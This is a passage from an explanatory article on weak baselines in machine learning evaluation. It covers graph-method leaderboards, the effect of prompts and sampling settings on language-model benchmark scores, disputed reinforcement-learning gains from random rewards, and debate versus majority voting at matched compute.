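If a paper reports 70 for a baseline and the best method scores 90, the gap is 20 points. If another paper had already reported 80 for that baseline, using the higher published score closes half the gap. This correction closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of the outdated cases. The extreme example is Peptides-struct, a dataset of molecules. The paper that introduced it reported a poor score for GCN, a simple and well-known graph method, but a later reassessment tuned GCN and got the best result of any method.

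The leaderboard is more useful for finding suspicious scores than for proving that a baseline was weak. It may merge results from different test procedures, and it treats "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same method. When a paper does not say how many runs it averaged, the analysis assumes four. When neither paper gives a standard deviation, it counts any difference as significant. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system missed more than a third of the results it should have extracted, so the leaderboard probably lacks some better scores.

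The best published score may also be high by chance. Suppose 20 papers measure the same method equally well, each with a typical random error of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 points above the true value. A new paper could run the baseline perfectly and still appear to have under-tuned it. A large gap between the two scores is a good reason to rerun the baseline with the settings from the higher-scoring paper, and the result is stronger evidence than either published score.

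### Language models on graphs

Some recent graph methods use large language models to read the text attached to each item, such as a paper's abstract, and then predict the item's category. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) compared published results for these methods with baselines that need little compute, on 24 tasks from three studies. Each baseline had 50 tuning trials and used only validation data to choose its settings. Its score was compared with the highest one the original study reported for any method based on a language model.

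The strongest baseline overall, Correct & Smooth, first predicts categories from word counts and then adjusts each prediction using the items linked to it. It trailed the best language-model method by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 of the 24 tasks it was within three points or ahead. Of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, the language-model methods were significantly better on 12 and Correct & Smooth on one. On a dataset from Reddit, the language-model methods led by more than ten points. Their advantage is real on many tasks but often small, given how much more computation they need. Podstawski did not rerun the language-model methods, so the results do not show how well they would do with the same tuning.

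Podstawski also checked where the published baseline scores came from. In one table of a 2026 paper, all 32 baseline scores were identical to those in an earlier paper. The newer paper described its settings as adopted from the earlier one, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores were copied. Elsewhere, two papers reported 94.2% and 81.8% for GraphGPT on the same dataset split. The input features may have differed, so the gap does not show that either score is wrong, but copying either one into a third paper without checking would be unsafe.

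A comparison with a trivial rule can expose faults that tuning would not fix. One study reported that models using only text were about 29% accurate on Cora, a collection of research papers, and concluded that the links between papers were enough to solve the task. The trivial rule of always guessing the most common category would score 30.4%. Podstawski found that the study's released code took the texts and the categories from two files in different orders, so most papers had the wrong category. A simple text classifier scored 29.1% with this fault and 80.9% without it. Podstawski could not confirm that the published result came from this code, but a text model that does no better than guessing should have prompted a check of the data.

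## Prompting and sampling language-model baselines

Many recent papers take an existing language model, train it further and report how much its test score improves. The baseline is the same model before the extra training. Researchers don't have to train this baseline, but its score depends heavily on how they ask the questions and mark the answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature sets how random the choice is: at 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. Researchers also set an output limit, which can cut off a long solution before it reaches an answer. The evaluation harness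 is the code that prompts the model, samples its answers and marks them. It has to find the final answer in the model's text, and a correct answer gets no credit if the harness doesn't recognise its format.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of these. Some prompts include a few solved problems, which show the model a method and the expected format. Others give only the question, with or without instructions. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried five prompts without solved problems on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

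| Prompt | Correct (%) | Answers the harness could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| From a study that reran many models | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| From a reinforcement learning project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The filler text raised the score from the developer's own prompt by 19.4 points. Shao and colleagues found that other random texts did not always help, so adding random text is not a reliable method. The number of readable answers explains only part of the differences in score, since the prompt with the most readable answers came third.

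### Tests with 30 or 40 questions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how sampling settings, hardware and random seeds affected the scores of nine models. They used MATH-500 and two smaller competition tests, AIME'24 with 30 questions and AMC'23 with 40. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. One model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Even with every setting fixed, a new random seed could move an AIME'24 score by up to 15 points.

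AIME'24 has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and a few lucky guesses can look like a new method's gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. In their tests, R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's solutions, averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The average of ten runs therefore has a standard error of 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points. Open-RS2, a version with additional reinforcement learning, averaged 31.3%. The difference of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. DeepScaleR, another such version, averaged 37.0%, and its lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors.

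Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested the models on the following year's competition, AIME'25, to see whether gains would hold on other questions, which repeated runs cannot show. DeepScaleR still led by 8.0 points. Most of the other versions of R1-Distill showed no significant improvement in the rerun, although the Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models without this earlier training. In the same harness, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three versions with reinforcement learning scored 76.5% to 79.4%. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which anyone could download, scored 82.9%. A paper that compares its method only with the starting model leaves out this stronger baseline. One project, Open Reasoner Zero, did beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of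 six tests.

### Running both models fairly

The developer's recommended settings are a good starting point, because they usually include a suitable prompt, temperature and output limit. They are not enough on their own, since Alibaba's default prompt had the lowest score in the prompt table. Researchers should also try several prompts on validation questions, with both the starting model and the trained one.

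Each model needs its own prompt search. Shao and colleagues made several models begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but cut that of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, from 36.8% to 8.2%. Using the same prompt for every model therefore doesn't tune them equally, just as using the same learning rate or embedding size doesn't.

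Once the prompts are fixed, both models should run in one harness on the same hardware, with an output limit long enough for both. Researchers can also test the harness. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, wrote the known correct answer to each of 1,819 problems in six formats and confirmed that the marking code accepted all of them. Mirzaei also stored the text of every model answer, so anyone can redo the marking without rerunning the models. Publishing individual answers matters most when a paper does not release the trained model.

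### Seven papers with low starting scores

Most of the training methods in dispute use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. In 2025 several papers reported that this worked with only one training problem, or with rewards that did not depend on the correct answer.

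Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers of this kind in 2025. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in Alibaba's releases or in reruns from a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu had co-supervised. In most of the papers, the starting score was much lower than the score from these sources. In several, even the trained model scored below the higher published score for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues suspected that poor prompts, faulty answer parsing, unsuitable temperatures and short output limits had lowered the starting scores.

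Some of Alibaba's scores came from prompts with solved examples, while the papers' scores came from prompts without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not fully fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. That is a reasonable minimum standard, but the comparison does not measure how much the training helped.

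*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. In its most striking experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded each answer at random with a probability of one half. Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The starting score was the 49.4% from the default prompt, so the model ended at 70.8%. Using the standardised starting score instead gives a much smaller gain:

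reported gain = 70.8 − 49.4 = 21.4

gain over the standardised score = 70.8 − 64.3 = 6.5

The baseline shortfall of 14.9 points would account for about 70% of the reported gain.

A reader pointed out in a comment that the 70.8 and the 64.3 came from different harnesses, and that the second might have raised every model's score by about 15 points. In that case, the trained model would have scored about 86% in the second harness, and the gain would have been as large as reported. Running both models in the same harness would settle the question. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They added that two other papers had also measured about 64% for the starting model. They also narrowed their main point, saying that if better prompts and settings can raise the score as much as training does,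 the training may not have improved reasoning.

Other results make a flat bonus of 15 points unlikely. Shao and colleagues repeated their training with each of the five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. Three of the prompts gave starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but the trained models reached similar final scores. A better prompt therefore helped the untrained model much more than the trained one. In reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues, three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.5% to 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reached with correct rewards in their own harness. These were different trained models, so the match is only indirect evidence against a flat bonus.

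The true gain from random rewards is probably much closer to 6.5 points than to 21.4, though finding the exact figure would require running both models in the same harness. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, links to released models, so such a run is now possible for at least this paper. The same calculation can't be applied to the other six papers, because their starting scores may have been low for other reasons.

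### How random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues used random rewards to show that training can bring out habits a model already has, not to propose a useful method. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers.

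The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. Random rewards should therefore push the model towards any given behaviour as often as away from it. But GRPO also includes a clipping rule, which limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of a token. According to Shao and colleagues, clipping favours tokens that already have a high probability, which strengthens the model's existing behaviour. When they removed clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average.

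Another experiment in *Spurious Rewards* rewarded any answer in the required format, correct or not. This alone added 13.8 points, so a gain of that size on this model and prompt is weak evidence that the model has become better at mathematics. The 2026 version of the paper states that such gains do not reflect real improvements in ability, and recommends that papers include training with meaningless rewards as a control. A new reward would then have to beat random rewards as well as the model before training.

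Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested when the surprising results hold. They suspected that the shortcuts work only on tasks a model can already do, and measured that ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem has an independent 10% chance of being right, pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A high pass@k with a low score on single answers means that the model can often find the solution in k attempts but can't reliably find it in one.

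The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and Operation is one part of another reasoning test.

| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | One training problem | Correct rewards, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
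| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

The shortcuts brought large gains for Qwen in mathematics and smaller ones for Llama on Operation, and each model had a high pass@k on that task. On the two weaker pairings of model and task, the shortcuts had little effect or made the model worse, while correct rewards still helped.

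A rival explanation is that Qwen models had seen the test questions during their original training. Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of MATH-500 questions and it completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time. It never did so for Operation questions, yet random rewards still raised its score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are not necessary for the effect.

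But their own starting score for Qwen on MATH-500 may be too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model in their harness, more than the 57.5% they report after training it with random rewards. The harnesses differ, so the apparent gain could come mostly or entirely from prompting and format. Because a low starting score makes a method look better, the failures are more convincing than the successes.

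### Matching calls and tokens

A comparison can also be unfair because one side gets more attempts at each question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal budgets for the trained model and its baseline among the reasons to doubt reported gains. The problem is especially common with methods that leave the model unchanged but make it plan, criticise its own work or debate with copies of itself, all of which use more computation than a single answer.

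The simplest way for a baseline to use the same computation as the proposed method is self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently each time, the majority of nine answers is right about 73% of the time. Any method that uses nine calls should have to beat this vote rather than a single call.

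Mirzaei compared seven methods with voting. Three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each answered 150 questions from MATH-500 and 150 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including criticism and discussion, and estimated how accurate voting would be with the same number of tokens. No method was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was significantly worse.

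On GSM8K with the smallest model, a single answer was right 72.0% of the time and a debate between three copies of the model was right 74.0% of the time, but the debate used almost nine times as many tokens. Voting with the same number of tokens as the debate was right 79.2% of the time. Debate was therefore about five points worse than voting, although that difference was not significant after correction for the number of methods tested.

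Another experiment had the model write eight solutions and choose the best, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model's choice was right 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, too small a difference to tell which method is better.

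In these comparisons, the elaborate method, rather than the baseline, is at risk of being poorly set up. Mirzaei fixed its settings in advance instead of tuning them, and the tests could not reliably detect differences smaller than about five or six points. One method, Reflexion, prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and tries again if not. The smallest model judged its answer correct every time, so it never retried. A different prompt might have produced more retries, so Mirzaei added a version that always retried, which also did worse than voting.

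*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate on a wider range of 23 open models. Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own twice, then voted. Each debate produced nine answers, so the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Test | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Vote of nine (%) |
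|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate scored four points higher than a single answer but no higher than the vote. Debate and the vote generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because each copy's input included the others' answers. Debate therefore used more computation even with the number of calls matched. Papers should report calls, generated tokens and total tokens, since which method comes out ahead can depend on the measure.

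Debate at first looked worse than it was because some discussions exceeded the models' context windows and the software gave no warning. Fixing this changed debate's average result from 1.8 points behind the vote to roughly level with it. Without the fix, the reassessment would have treated debate as unfairly as many papers treat their baselines.

Debate sometimes beats majority voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) used debate to work out product attributes that a listing implies but does not state. With ten calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o for each method, two agents debating over five rounds were right 87.91% of the time, compared with 86.69% for a majority vote and 85.68% for a single answer. The 1.2-point lead over voting depends on the number of agents and rounds. Five agents debating over two rounds also need ten calls, but they reached only 86.15%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful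 Cases* (2026) likewise found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with losses on some questions largely cancelling wins on others.

A better prompt for a single model can also change the result. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a baseline in which one model gets ten times the usual output limit and an instruction to work carefully, try several approaches and check the answer. On hard MMLU questions, a Qwen model scored 57.3% with the ordinary prompt, 60.7% with debate and 66.7% with the longer instruction. Debate used about 17,400 tokens per question and the single model about 600. Across three models and two tests, the instruction beat debate in four of six cases. In one of the other two, the same Qwen model scored 15 points higher with debate on hard word problems. On those problems, the instruction lowered another model's score, Ministral's, from 24.7% to 18.7%, so even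 a sensible prompt needs testing on each model before it is used as a baseline.
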